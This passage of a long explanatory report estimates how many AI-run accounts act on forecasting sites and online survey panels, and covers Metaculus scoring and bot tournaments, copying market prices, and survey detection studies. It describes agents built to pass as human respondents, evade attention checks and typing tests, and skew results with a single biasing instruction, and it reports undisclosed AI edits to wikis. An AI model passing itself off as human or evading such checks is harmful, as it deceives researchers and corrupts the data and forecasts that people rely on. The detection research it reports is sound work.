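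The known cases are also a skewed sample, because each was exposed in some way. The Zurich team came forward. TomWikiAssist's prose was recognizable, and the agent admitted what it was when editors raised the matter. About half of the accounts on DseWiki had names that referred to OpenAI. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, announced that it had found unapproved edits by agents it believes OpenAI operated. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that these were almost all tests, on pages that general readers don't see. The foundation found them only when it searched for them after similar incidents elsewhere. An account with well-written, on-topic posts and an owner who has no reason to confess would not appear among the known cases. There may be very few such accounts or a great many.

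A method biologists use to count fish can also estimate the number of AI-run accounts. Suppose moderators flag 50 accounts as AI and a filter, working separately, flags 40, with 20 accounts on both lists. The filter has found 20 of the moderators' 50, or 40%. If it finds 40% of all AI-run accounts, there are 100 in total. The two lists together contain 70 accounts, so about 30 are on neither list.

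The estimate will be too low if accounts that fool the filter also tend to fool the moderators, which seems likely. It also requires some overlap between the accounts the filter catches and those the moderators catch. On r/changemyview, Reddit's filters had caught 21 of the Zurich accounts, while the moderators say they knew nothing of the experiment until the researchers wrote to them.

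## Can a forecasting track record separate people from AI?

Metaculus comes much closer than Reddit to testing whether reputation can distinguish people from AI. Developers register their bots openly and enter them on the same questions as people, and the site scores everyone by the same formula. Reddit can't run such a test on karma because it doesn't know how many of its accounts AI runs. On Metaculus, a top score was still a fairly good sign that a forecaster was human in the first half of 2025, but it was a poor sign by the summer of 2026.

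### How Metaculus scores a forecaster

Metaculus bases its peer score on the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. For an event that occurred, a forecast of 80% scores ln 0.8, or −0.22, and a forecast of 20% scores −1.61. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the peer score is the average difference between one forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100.

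Suppose Alex, Bailey and Cedar forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, as before, and the event happens. Alex beats Bailey by 28.8 points and Cedar by 138.6, so Alex's peer score is the average, 83.7. Bailey gets 40.5 and Cedar −124.2. The three scores add up to zero, as peer scores on a question always do.

A record built from peer scores therefore depends on who else forecasts the same questions. If an undeclared AI-run account forecasts 90% on the question, Alex's score drops from 83.7 to 51.9, although Alex's forecast hasn't changed. If a site admitted only people above a fixed peer score, the arrival of good AI-run accounts would make it harder for humans to get in.

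A tournament ranks participants by the sum of their peer scores, with zero for any question they skipped. This favors those who do better than average and answer every question, and software can easily avoid skipping any.

### The bots catch up with the professionals

Between 7 January and 15 April 2026, Metaculus ran a tournament with 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Questions opened at all hours, and the bots had an hour and a half to answer each one. Ten Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus hires largely for their track records, answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each and could read and discuss one another's forecasts, which the bots could not see.

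Metaculus then picked the ten bots with the highest total scores on the questions the Pros had not been given, and combined their forecasts into one. It also combined the ten Pros' forecasts into one. The bot team had therefore passed a reputation threshold of its own, and Metaculus compares the selection to a qualification tournament.

The head-to-head score for a yes-or-no question that resolves Yes is 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability). Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The last column of the table converts each average score into the probability the bots would have given to the actual outcome of a single question if the Pros had given it 50%.

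| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Bots' figure where Pros gave 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 45% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 46% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 42% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 41% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes 0 | 49.9% |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The Pros finished ahead in both 2026 seasons, but by margins that chance could easily produce. Judging by how much the spring scores varied from question to question, Metaculus would need about 800 shared questions, eight times as many as it had, to confirm a true gap of 1.25 points.

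A threshold admits accounts one at a time, so comparing individuals is closer to what it does. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, and two bots narrowly beat the tenth, so a cutoff just above the best bot would have excluded one Pro. In summer, Wilson found that only four of the ten Pros beat every bot, so the same kind of cutoff would have excluded six of the best human forecasters Metaculus could hire.

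A track record still separates good bots from bad ones. Wilson pooled all 274 of the summer's bots into one team, which scored −12.08 against the Pros, far worse than the top ten did. In spring, too, adding bots beyond the best ten made the team less accurate. A threshold on past accuracy therefore still selects good forecasters, but many of them are now bots.

### Where would the cut have to fall?

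Few people are Pros, so the Metaculus Cup, the site's most popular contest for humans, gives a better picture of ordinary members. In the Spring 2026 Cup, a Metaculus-run bot built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd against 1,130 people. Such bots search the news, run the same prompt of about 30 lines five times and submit a combination of the answers.

A rule that admitted only the top 10% would have let in about 113 entrants, including the bot, which ranked 33rd. The rule would have excluded about nine in ten people. Keeping the bot out would have required a cutoff at 32nd place, roughly the top 3%.

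A better bot, built by the forecasting company Preseen, came third in the contest, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with the company. A cutoff strict enough to exclude that bot would have admitted only two people.

Much of the Metaculus bot's high rank came from forecasting so many of the questions. Among the 54 entrants who forecast more than three quarters of them, it was again 33rd, which is below the middle, so everyone who beat it was a regular. A threshold that counted only regulars would have judged its skill more fairly, but it would also have excluded more than a thousand people regardless of their accuracy.

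On 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, even though the contest was aimed at people. A stricter cutoff would therefore have raised the share of AI among those who passed. In July, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, had reported that Metaculus forecasters gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the Cup.

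One Cup has only about fifty questions, so it proves little about any single entrant. Alexander noted in July that just two of the people in the spring's top ten were also in the summer contest's top ten at that point, along with two of the bots. Another of Preseen's bots had fallen from the top ten to about 40th. An operator or a person could pass a threshold based on one season by luck, and a good forecaster could miss it through bad luck.

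Metaculus estimates that general-purpose models, used without special forecasting software, have been gaining about 0.9 peer-score points a month, or about 11 a year. The best and worst of the ten Pros in spring were less than 7 points apart, so a reputation threshold that rose as fast as the models improved would pass all of them within a year. Adding specialized software to a model raised its score by another 5 to 11 points in autumn 2025. By November 2026, Alexander (2026) judged in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialized AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on standard questions and that general models are about six months behind them.

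### ForecastBench and the price of a good record

Like Metaculus, the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute compares AI with people. Its benchmark, ForecastBench, scores AI systems against members of the public and against superforecasters, who have outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. Half of the questions come from data series such as share prices, and half come from forecasting sites and prediction markets.

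In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the median public forecast had fallen from second to 22nd on the leaderboard in a year. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). A threshold set at the level of an ordinary member of the public would therefore already have admitted about twenty AI entries.

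The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from markets. The institute cautions that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and used a statistical adjustment to cover the two years since.

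*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objects that the 2024 baseline comes from individuals who worked largely alone and rarely updated, while superforecasters normally work in teams and revise often. This is a fair criticism of the benchmark, though the company has an obvious interest in making it. Its other evidence, that Metaculus's Pros were beating AI by a large margin, is now out of date. The margin had nearly vanished in the spring result, which Metaculus published in September.

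Copying is the more interesting objection to relying on track records. For each market question, ForecastBench shows entrants the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) recomputed the scores of 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than that price. None demonstrably beat it after the analysis adjusted for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

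Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9 on the benchmark's index, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi. That score would have matched or beaten 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries, so someone who only copied the price would have finished in about the top quarter.

Dominus also compared the benchmark's own baseline models with and without the market price. They scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, close to the 50 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time. Some of these models' apparent forecasting skill therefore comes from copying the market price with small errors. The same could be true of a person with a good record, since the superforecasters could also see the price.

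Metaculus has the same weakness. Its Community Prediction has an average peer score of 14.8 and would have placed in the top ten of the site's overall leaderboard in every two-year period since 2016. According to the Metaculus scoring guide, a member who always copied it could get decent scores. So the site hides the Community Prediction for a while when a question opens, and many tournaments hide it for longer. This makes a track record better evidence of independent judgment, but it doesn't separate people from bots, because the prediction is hidden from both.

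### Who may enter as what

Since scores don't separate people from bots, Metaculus uses rules to tell them apart. Bots in its tournaments must run with no human in the loop, according to the Metaculus tournament page. Each bot must post a comment explaining each forecast, and its maker must let staff inspect the code. Each user may have one bot eligible for prizes.

Bots can win prize money in some contests but not in others. The seasonal bot tournament has a $50,000 prize pool, and bots can also win money in Market Pulse, a finance contest where Preseen's bot finished first, ahead of every human. In the Metaculus Cup, bots compete only for comparison, according to Metaculus (2026).

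Human contestants may use AI tools but must make the final decision themselves, whereas bots must forecast without a person deciding. A forecast of 37% looks the same whether a member spent an hour on it, read an AI's analysis and agreed, or pasted in the AI's number without reading the analysis. Only the last breaks the rule for humans, and the member's score would not reveal it.

The one-entry rule protects the prize money by stopping a contestant from collecting a second share through another account. Each contestant's share is proportional to the square of their summed peer scores. If three people finish with 300, 400 and 500 points, the squares are 90,000, 160,000 and 250,000, so the leader takes half the pool. If the leader secretly entered a second, identical account and the scores stayed the same, the two accounts together would take two thirds.

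Metaculus may ask prize winners for proof of identity and tax forms before paying them. The check applies to the few accounts that win money, so someone who wants only a good record, or wants to shift a published forecast, can run an account for years without being checked.

Metaculus has also had to remove an accidental advantage for bots. Some numeric questions, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, could only have whole-number answers. Bots submit forecasts through a programming interface, so some could put all their probability on the whole numbers and none in between. People drawing a curve on a screen couldn't do this. Those bots scored higher without forecasting more accurately, and the site now converts such questions to a format that treats everyone alike.

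### Do bots count in the Community Prediction?

Metaculus's Community Prediction weights recent forecasts heavily. It takes each member's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest to newest, and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n. With 100 forecasters, the newest forecast counts about 8,000 times as much as the oldest, and the newest thirteen together carry just over half the weight.

Giving recent forecasts more weight keeps the figure current when news breaks, but it also lets fewer accounts control it. An operator would need 51 accounts to control a plain median of 100 forecasts. Under these weights, 13 accounts that forecast last and agree would be enough, until other members responded. None of those accounts would need a track record.

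By default, a Metaculus forecast lapses after a tenth of the question's lifetime unless the member confirms or changes it. Metaculus introduced this rule to clear out stale opinions, but it also favors AI, because busy people will often let their forecasts lapse and software can renew them on schedule.

Metaculus excludes declared bots by default, as its FAQ still stated in November 2026, and a sidebar label marks any question that includes them.

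In September 2025 a developer with the username lsabor (2025) proposed changing that policy, submitting code that would have included bots by default on every new question. A colleague listed problems to fix first. For example, some tournament questions asked bots to predict how the Community Prediction would move, so bots would have been forecasting a number they helped to set. Another reviewer found the code sound but asked everyone to wait for the product team, and there was talk of starting on 1 January. The November 2026 FAQ indicates that the change did not take effect.

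The tournament results suggest that including every bot would have been a mistake. A median of all the bots does much worse than a median of the best ten. Metaculus also ran more than 60 of the 173 spring entrants itself, using one prompt on different models, so it would have had over a third of the bots' votes. If Metaculus wants the accuracy that good bots offer, a reputation threshold is a sensible way to admit them based on their records.

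### Where money takes the place of reputation

Good Judgment Open, the public site of the company behind *Not So Fast*, resembles Metaculus. It scores members on accuracy, but its consensus counts a newcomer's forecast as much as a veteran's. The company may invite members with long, strong records to join its superforecasters.

On prediction markets, by contrast, members trade contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents on a contract that pays $1 implies a chance of about 60%. Manifold uses play money, while Polymarket and Kalshi use real money. Polymarket was originally built around cryptocurrency wallets, and Kalshi, a federally regulated exchange in the United States, checks its customers' identities. All three let programs trade through a programming interface.

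In a market, a trader's influence depends on how much they stake. Ten accounts with $100 each can push a price about as far as one account with $1,000, so opening more accounts doesn't in itself give an operator more influence. This makes real-money markets fairly resistant to the Sybil attacks that threaten a median of forecasts. Play money weakens this protection if each new account comes with a free balance. An operator can also trade back and forth between their own accounts, which makes a market look busier, and its price better supported, than it is.

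Money also works as a kind of track record. Traders have more to bet after they are right and less after they are wrong, so their influence on prices depends on their past accuracy. This rewards good AI as readily as good people. Alexander met a startup founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. If so, the account's capacity to move prices grew about 57,000-fold, with no age limit or approval rating to slow it down. The founder said he couldn't repeat this because his AI had already taken the easy money and rival AIs were competing for the rest.

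A founder's story is weak evidence of typical returns, and it doesn't show how much of the trading AI does. A count of automated trades wouldn't show that either, because a market could be mostly automated and contain very little AI judgment. Suppose a contract on an event costs 47 cents on one exchange, and the contract against it costs 50 cents on another. A program that buys both spends 97 cents and collects $1 whatever happens, using only a list of prices and some subtraction. Other programs continuously offer to buy slightly below the current price and sell slightly above it. Traders used both kinds of software long before language models.

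Kalshi's identity check shows who owns an account, but not who or what chose the trades. Kalshi has little reason to mind, because a market price isn't meant to be a count of human opinions. A journalist would be wrong, though, to report from that price that "people think" an event has a 60% chance.

### Undeclared AI forecasters

No one appears to have published a count of undeclared AI-run accounts on any forecasting site. The results above can't provide one because they describe bots whose makers registered them, but they do help in judging how likely it is that undeclared accounts exist.

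Building a forecasting record with a bot is cheap. In a survey of developers who entered the autumn 2025 bot tournament, the top fifteen winners reported spending an average of about $1.40 per question. At that rate, reaching Metaculus's published minimum of 75 resolved questions for a Pro Forecaster would cost $105, and matching the median Pro's 900 or so questions would cost about $1,260. Buying forecasts costs more. Alexander paid one company $8 for a single answer, and 75 answers at that price would cost $600.

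Metaculus also wants Pros to have a year of experience and a history of clear written reasoning. A bot's operator can meet the first requirement by waiting, and the bot can supply the reasoning, since every declared bot in the tournaments already has to post an explanation. Hiring is a better barrier because Metaculus deals directly with the person.

An operator can save money by researching each question once and submitting the same forecasts from many accounts. For 75 forecasts, a hundred accounts would cost about $105 in model fees, little more than one account, and each would earn the same good record. But matching histories are an obvious pattern for the site to search for. If every account researched its questions separately, the fees would be about $10,500, and the histories would probably still resemble one another because the same model tends to repeat its mistakes. Forecasts are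 unusually well suited to this search, since the site has a dated number from every account on every question.

The motive to pass a bot off as a human seems weaker on a forecasting site than on a survey panel. Metaculus offers bot developers about $175,000 a year in prizes and publishes their rankings, so someone who wants credit for a good bot can get it openly. Those who still hide their bots might want something the site reserves for humans, such as Cup prizes, a reputation as a gifted forecaster, or a say in a forecast that journalists and officials read. Cup prizes may require proof of identity, but a person can influence the forecast without any track record.

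AI-assisted participants are a separate group, and there are surely many of them. De Neufville reports that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. Metaculus's review of the field cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. That model dates from 2023, and current models are far better. Most members who use AI this way are following the rules, and their forecasts count in full.

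This blurs the human baseline against which Metaculus measures AI. By May 2026, its chart of general-purpose models showed the best of them approaching the Community Prediction. Better models would produce this result, but so would a community that increasingly starts from the same models' answers, even with no undeclared bots on the site. To tell which explanation is right, Metaculus would need a group of people forecasting under conditions that ensured they weren't using AI.

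## How much online survey data now comes from AI?

Unlike Metaculus, survey researchers have a small group of participants they know to be working without AI. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) compared 211 people who took a survey in person with respondents who took the same survey on seven online platforms. Of the in-person group, 2.4% failed at least one of five tests for AI. Online, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk.

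These figures, published in October 2026, are probably the best available, but people can fail the tests without using AI. A failure also doesn't show whether a person pasted in a chatbot's answer or an autonomous agent took the survey. Researchers who looked only for agents flagged about 1% of respondents or fewer everywhere except Mechanical Turk, while those who looked for people using chatbots have reported rates from 0% to 84%. The argument over these numbers began with an experiment that didn't try to measure how common AI respondents were.

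### An agent with a persona and a memory

In November 2025, Westwood described an AI agent built to answer surveys as a particular person would. For each run, the agent drew a new persona, with age, gender, race, education, income, party and home state, using odds based on Census estimates. A language model, usually OpenAI's o4-mini, then answered every question as that person. It kept its earlier answers in memory to avoid contradicting itself.

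Westwood tested 300 of these personas on 20 attention checks, which panels use to catch careless respondents. The agent made 10 mistakes in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. Its answers were also consistent with each persona. Personas with the lowest incomes reported an average rent of $591 a month, and those with the highest reported $2,154. An 88-year-old grandmother reported having three children but spending no time at children's sporting events, because hers had grown up.

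Some questions were designed to catch software. One told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time. Others were reverse shibboleths, tasks that are easy for a language model but that almost no person can do, such as quoting the Constitution exactly. The agent declined 97.7% of them. Some of its other answers were less convincing. It correctly named about 75% of state capitals, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person, and there were two statements on a scale measuring people's appetite for chaos that no persona ever agreed with.

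Westwood also showed how such an agent could distort results. After he added one sentence telling it never to give answers negative toward China, the share of personas naming China as America's main military rival fell from 86% to 12%. He then used the agent to rerun a well-known experiment on whether people are more willing to support a military strike on a non-democracy than on a democracy. The agent guessed the hypothesis in over 84% of trials, and its answers showed an effect 22 percentage points larger than the original human sample's. Unlike careless people, whose noise tends to hide an effect, this agent would have exaggerated it.

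However, the agent never joined a panel or had to stay in one, and in most of the trials it didn't fill in a survey page. To save time, Westwood had the model generate its answers directly, without the slower software that reads pages, moves the mouse and types. He documented the full process only as an example. The 99.8% therefore measures how good the answers were and doesn't show whether a platform would have noticed how they were entered. Westwood also had no human sample to compare the answers with, and he writes that he isn't claiming that such respondents dominate online panels.

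How an AI agent enters its answers strongly affects whether it is caught. Zhang and colleagues extended Westwood's instructions and gave them to three commercial agents that can operate a web browser. When the agents worked alone, a test of typing patterns caught every run they finished. When a person helped, one of the three agents failed at least one of the five tests in only two thirds of its runs, though a flaw in the survey's design may explain part of that. The study did not test Westwood's exact agent because, to prevent misuse, he has withheld the scripts that enter its answers.

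### Counting agents on real platforms

Zhang and colleagues started with 12 tests and kept the five that worked. Fewer than 2% of the in-person group failed each of the five, compared with more than 40% of the commercial agents. The other seven either passed nearly all the agents or failed more than 16% of real people. The best of the five looks for typing that is unusually fast or even, too few keystrokes, and suspicious pasting. Another is a multi-part reverse shibboleth, and two use instructions in transparent text that only software would read. The last is reCAPTCHA v3, a service that scores how likely a visitor is to be human.

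| Where people answered | Respondents | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five | Implied AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% | – |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% | 4% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% | 6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% | 9% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% | 10% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% | 12% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 18% |
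| Mechanical Turk | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% | 40% |

The last column corrects for false alarms. If 4% of Prolific's respondents were AI and 2.4% of the others failed by mistake, about 6% would fail. The correction assumes that the tests catch every AI respondent and that people fail as rarely at home as in person. The second assumption is doubtful, because unsupervised people at home can look up answers and paste text. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such people may account for some of the failures.

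The samples are also small. Prolific's 6% is 12 people out of 200, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 10% and doesn't differ reliably from the in-person rate. In a commentary in the same journal, *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) concluded that AI bots had significantly penetrated every major survey platform. That is too strong for Prolific, but fair for Mechanical Turk and probably for the Qualtrics panel.

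The other large comparison, from April 2026, produced much lower figures. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, which Prolific funded, covers 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from 10 platforms. Its main test looked for signs that software was running the browser. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the test flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses in 12 of the samples and about 16% of the 400 from Mechanical Turk. Mechanical Turk therefore accounted for about 64 flagged responses, more than all the other samples combined.

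Andrew Gordon, the lead author and a Prolific employee, thinks even those 64 came from old-fashioned scripts rather than language models. The flagged answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas three AI agents that the team ran through the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. His conclusion is reasonable for the responses the test caught, but a capable agent that got past the test would have looked like one of the best respondents in the sample.

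The two studies' results for Prolific are closer than they look, since Zhang's typing test alone flagged only 1.5%. The gap is wide on other platforms. The same test flagged between 3.8% and 11.8% on the five platforms other than Prolific and Mechanical Turk, compared with 1% or less in the Prolific-funded study. Pasted text could explain part of the gap, because pasting can fail a typing test but shouldn't look like an automated browser. The two teams also sampled different sets of platforms.

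Mechanical Turk's closure has since removed the worst case from the market. The workers and the scripts may simply have moved to other platforms.

### People with a chatbot open

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found no agents, but they collected their data in July and August 2025, before browser agents were widely available. They measured how many participants used AI to help them answer. They paid 250 people to each answer one of several versions of a survey about drones and privacy, and recorded when each person copied or pasted text. They flagged anyone who copied the survey's text and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, pasted at least once for every open-ended question, or admitted using AI.

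The basic version of the survey flagged 4 of 50 respondents on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (84%), though both groups had approval ratings above 98%. With samples this small, the true rates could be anywhere from about 2% to 19% on Prolific and from 70% to 93% on Mechanical Turk, but chance can't explain a gap that large. No one on Prolific had an internet address closely related to another respondent's, but 41% of respondents on Mechanical Turk did, so some of them may not have been separate people.

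*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) gives a still higher figure for Prolific. In a pilot study, 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question, and chatbots had obviously written some of the answers. The 45% is an upper limit on AI use, because people also copy text for innocent reasons, such as looking up a word. In Xu and Malkin's data, 31% of participants copied or pasted at least once, but only 23% met the stricter rules for suspected AI use.

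In their main study, Rilla and colleagues blocked pasting, and 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste. The team also hid an instruction in white text that would lead software to mention hazelnuts, and 16 participants (1.6%) mentioned them. Only two of those 16 had a low reCAPTCHA score. Across all participants, 2.7% had a low score.

The fish-counting method is hard to apply to these numbers. The sample must have been about 1,000 people, so about 27 had low scores, 16 mentioned hazelnuts and 2 did both. The method gives 27 × 16 ÷ 2 = 216 AI respondents, more than a fifth of the sample. That is almost certainly far too high, because the method assumes that everyone on each list is AI, and many real people get low reCAPTCHA scores. Still, the small overlap is a reason not to rely on either check alone. Rilla and colleagues also found identical nonsensical answers from several participants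 who had passed every check.

Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of about 800 Prolific participants in which about a third said they had used AI to help with open-ended survey questions, most of them only sometimes. The share who have ever used AI should be higher than the share who use it in any one survey. For example, if a third of participants use AI in a quarter of their surveys, about 8% of the people in a typical survey will be using it, the same rate that Xu and Malkin found on Prolific.

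Almost all of this evidence concerns written answers, and people who use a chatbot to write may still click through the multiple-choice questions themselves. Xu and Malkin included a multiple-choice question to test whether participants had understood a paragraph. The leading chatbots all answered it correctly, but only 67% of the participants Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI did, compared with 91% of everyone else. Many of the suspected AI users had probably let a chatbot write their text and then clicked at random.

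What counts as contamination depends on how a participant used AI and which answers are analyzed. AI-assisted participants may choose the multiple-choice answers themselves, perhaps carelessly, but have a chatbot write their comments. The same survey could easily have heavy contamination in its text boxes and hardly any in its headline percentage. If an autonomous agent takes the survey, all of its answers are contamination.

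### Seven figures for one platform

Differences between platforms explain much of the spread in these estimates, but the estimates for Prolific alone range from 1% or less to 45%.

| Share of Prolific participants | What the researchers counted | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | Copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question | Rilla and colleagues, pilot |
| About 33% | Said they had ever used AI on open-ended questions | Stanford Graduate School of Business |
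| 8% | Showed suspicious copying and pasting, or admitted using AI | Xu and Malkin |
| 6% | Failed any of five AI tests | Zhang and colleagues |
| 4.7% | Tried to copy or paste on pages that blocked it | Rilla and colleagues, main study |
| 1.5% | Failed the typing test | Zhang and colleagues |
| 1% or less | Appeared to be running an automated browser | *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* |

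The top three rows concern people getting help, and the bottom row concerns software working alone. They could all be roughly right at once.

Detectors also make mistakes, and some make many. In *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025) used four OpenAI models to judge whether AI had written the answers to seven past surveys. In one set of 198 answers, collected on Prolific in March 2024, GPT-4 classified 62% as AI-written and GPT-3.5 Turbo classified 18%. Another method, which compares each answer with answers generated in advance by a chatbot, classified none as AI-written at its strictest setting.

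Four of the seven surveys dated from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so any answers flagged as AI in them were presumably false alarms. GPT-4 flagged 42% of those older answers and 54% of the newer ones. If it catches all AI text, about 20% of the newer answers were AI-written, because 20% plus 42% of the remaining 80% is about 54%. The same correction gives 25% to 32% for the other three models. Without the correction, the four models' estimates range from 31% to 56%. The corrected figures are rough, because the older and newer surveys asked about different subjects, and the true share would be higher if the models missed some AI text.

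Even a fairly accurate detector can overstate the share of AI respondents when that share is small. In *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026), a reCAPTCHA score caught 96% of agents and passed 93% of people. If a researcher applied it to 1,000 respondents, 10 of whom were agents, it would flag about 10 agents and 69 people. The apparent AI rate would be 8% when the true rate was 1%, and nearly nine in ten of the flagged respondents would be human.

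### How far to trust Prolific's detector

The low estimate for agents depends on the accuracy of Prolific's detector. In the company's validation test, the detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and none of the 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch.

A detector that wrongly flagged 2.4% of people would still have about a 5% chance of clearing 124 in a row, so 124 correct results don't prove that the false-alarm rate is zero. In the field study, the detector flagged fewer than 48 of the 4,800 responses outside Mechanical Turk, while a 2.4% false-alarm rate would have produced about 115 false flags. It therefore can't have wrongly flagged more than about 1% of the people there.

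Missed agents are the greater worry. Prolific produced the 125 agent surveys by running only five programs 25 times each. Repeated runs of one program tend to behave alike, so this is closer to a sample of five than of 125. Even if the five had been chosen at random from the agents in use, which they weren't, a check that caught all five could still miss as many as 45% of agent types.

Four of the five were commercial products, which may be the easiest to catch. When Xu and Malkin tested three commercial browser agents on their own survey in February 2026, Google's refused to complete it in all 90 attempts. Anthropic's disclosed AI use in 34 of the 35 surveys it finished, and Perplexity's did so in 27 of 28. Someone who wanted an agent to pass as human would have to choose or build a different one.

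Prolific built the detector, and its engineers also built the fifth agent to avoid detection, so the test did include an adversary of sorts, though a weak one. Gordon notes that it was the only one of the five to fail ordinary attention checks at a significant rate, while Westwood's agent almost never failed them.

Zhang and colleagues gave their own tests a harder trial. Independent experts who hadn't seen the tests designed six agents, and the tests caught all six every time. The designer of a seventh agent knew every test and could practice on the survey. That agent passed all four of the tests it tried to beat, every time. The designer didn't try to beat reCAPTCHA, because that would have violated web browsers' terms and conditions. No one appears to have put Prolific's detector through a trial like this. *PNAS* has raised this problem, and so has another journal, in which *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated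 Contamination in Online Research* observes that platforms' defenses still lack independent validation against adversaries.

The seventh agent took an average of 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people. It cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1, far more than the $0.05 that Westwood estimated. Zhang and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring. Tchernichovski and Jacoby are less reassured because the cost of running AI has been falling fast. The agent would break even on a $1 survey if its cost fell by 84%.

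Another weakness of Prolific's validation is that it relied on reputation to identify humans. Gordon recruited the participants with the highest approval ratings "to make sure we had genuinely human respondents". If an AI-run account had earned such a rating and then passed the detector, the test would have counted it as a correctly identified human. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by meeting their participants in person.

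### The dispute over the evidence

Much of the reassurance about AI survey responses comes from people with ties to Prolific. In a letter titled *The AI agent debate in online research*, its chief executive, Bradley (2026), wrote that the threat on the platforms researchers use appeared "more hypothetical than empirical". The letter also promoted a guarantee that refunds customers twice the cost of any response in which an AI agent is detected. The Prolific-funded study has two authors who work for the company and a third who used to advise it. The other authors told Retraction Watch that Prolific hadn't paid them. Gordon also co-wrote the reply to Westwood that *PNAS* rejected.

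Westwood has no reported stake in a survey company, but he has gained recognition for raising the alarm. His paper won a Cozzarelli Prize, which *PNAS* awards to outstanding papers. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* quotes him as saying, "We can no longer trust that survey responses are coming from real people," which is a stronger claim than his paper makes. The article also credits him with testing every AI detection method in use and finding that all of them failed. But most of his trials never reached the stage at which typing and mouse tests operate, and later studies found those tests among the most effective.

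His critics overstate some things too. In their rejected reply, Rothschild and colleagues complain that nobody can check Westwood's main claims because he withheld his code. According to his paper, he published the code that generates and analyzes the answers and withheld only the scripts that submit them to Qualtrics. Other researchers can therefore check the 99.8% figure, but not how well the complete agent would do on a live survey.

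The critics have a stronger case against a follow-up study. Early in 2026, Westwood and Samuel Frederick audited one platform, using typing speed and pasting to identify AI, and called contamination "real and substantial" in their title. Rothschild and colleagues object that the study didn't include its questionnaire, sampling method or analysis, and gave no evidence that the usual steps to discourage AI use were taken before a rate was reported. Those steps can make a large difference. In Xu and Malkin's study, suspected AI use on Prolific fell from 8% to zero when the survey asked people not to use AI, though with 50 people in each group that could have been luck. But many surveys take no such steps, and for them the higher rate found without those steps is the relevant one.

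Westwood told Retraction Watch that he had turned down an invitation to work on the Prolific study. He cited the company's financial interest and said that nobody could verify the results because Prolific hadn't made its detector available to outside researchers. Prolific does offer the detector to customers who run their surveys in Qualtrics, but that doesn't mean they are free to examine it or try to defeat it.

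Gordon and Westwood disagree less than their language suggests. Gordon accepts that an agent can complete a survey convincingly, and Westwood accepts that he doesn't know how many do. When a search finds few agents, Gordon takes that as evidence that there are few, while Westwood expects the best agents to go unnoticed. Westwood also argues that even a few dozen could matter in a close poll.

Zhang and colleagues, who all work at universities, take a position somewhere between them. They found more suspicious responses than the Prolific study did. But they think it unlikely that many sophisticated agents are evading their tests, partly because the enrollment procedures on platforms such as Prolific seem to prevent anyone from launching agents in large numbers. They reviewed those procedures but didn't report trying to get an agent through them.

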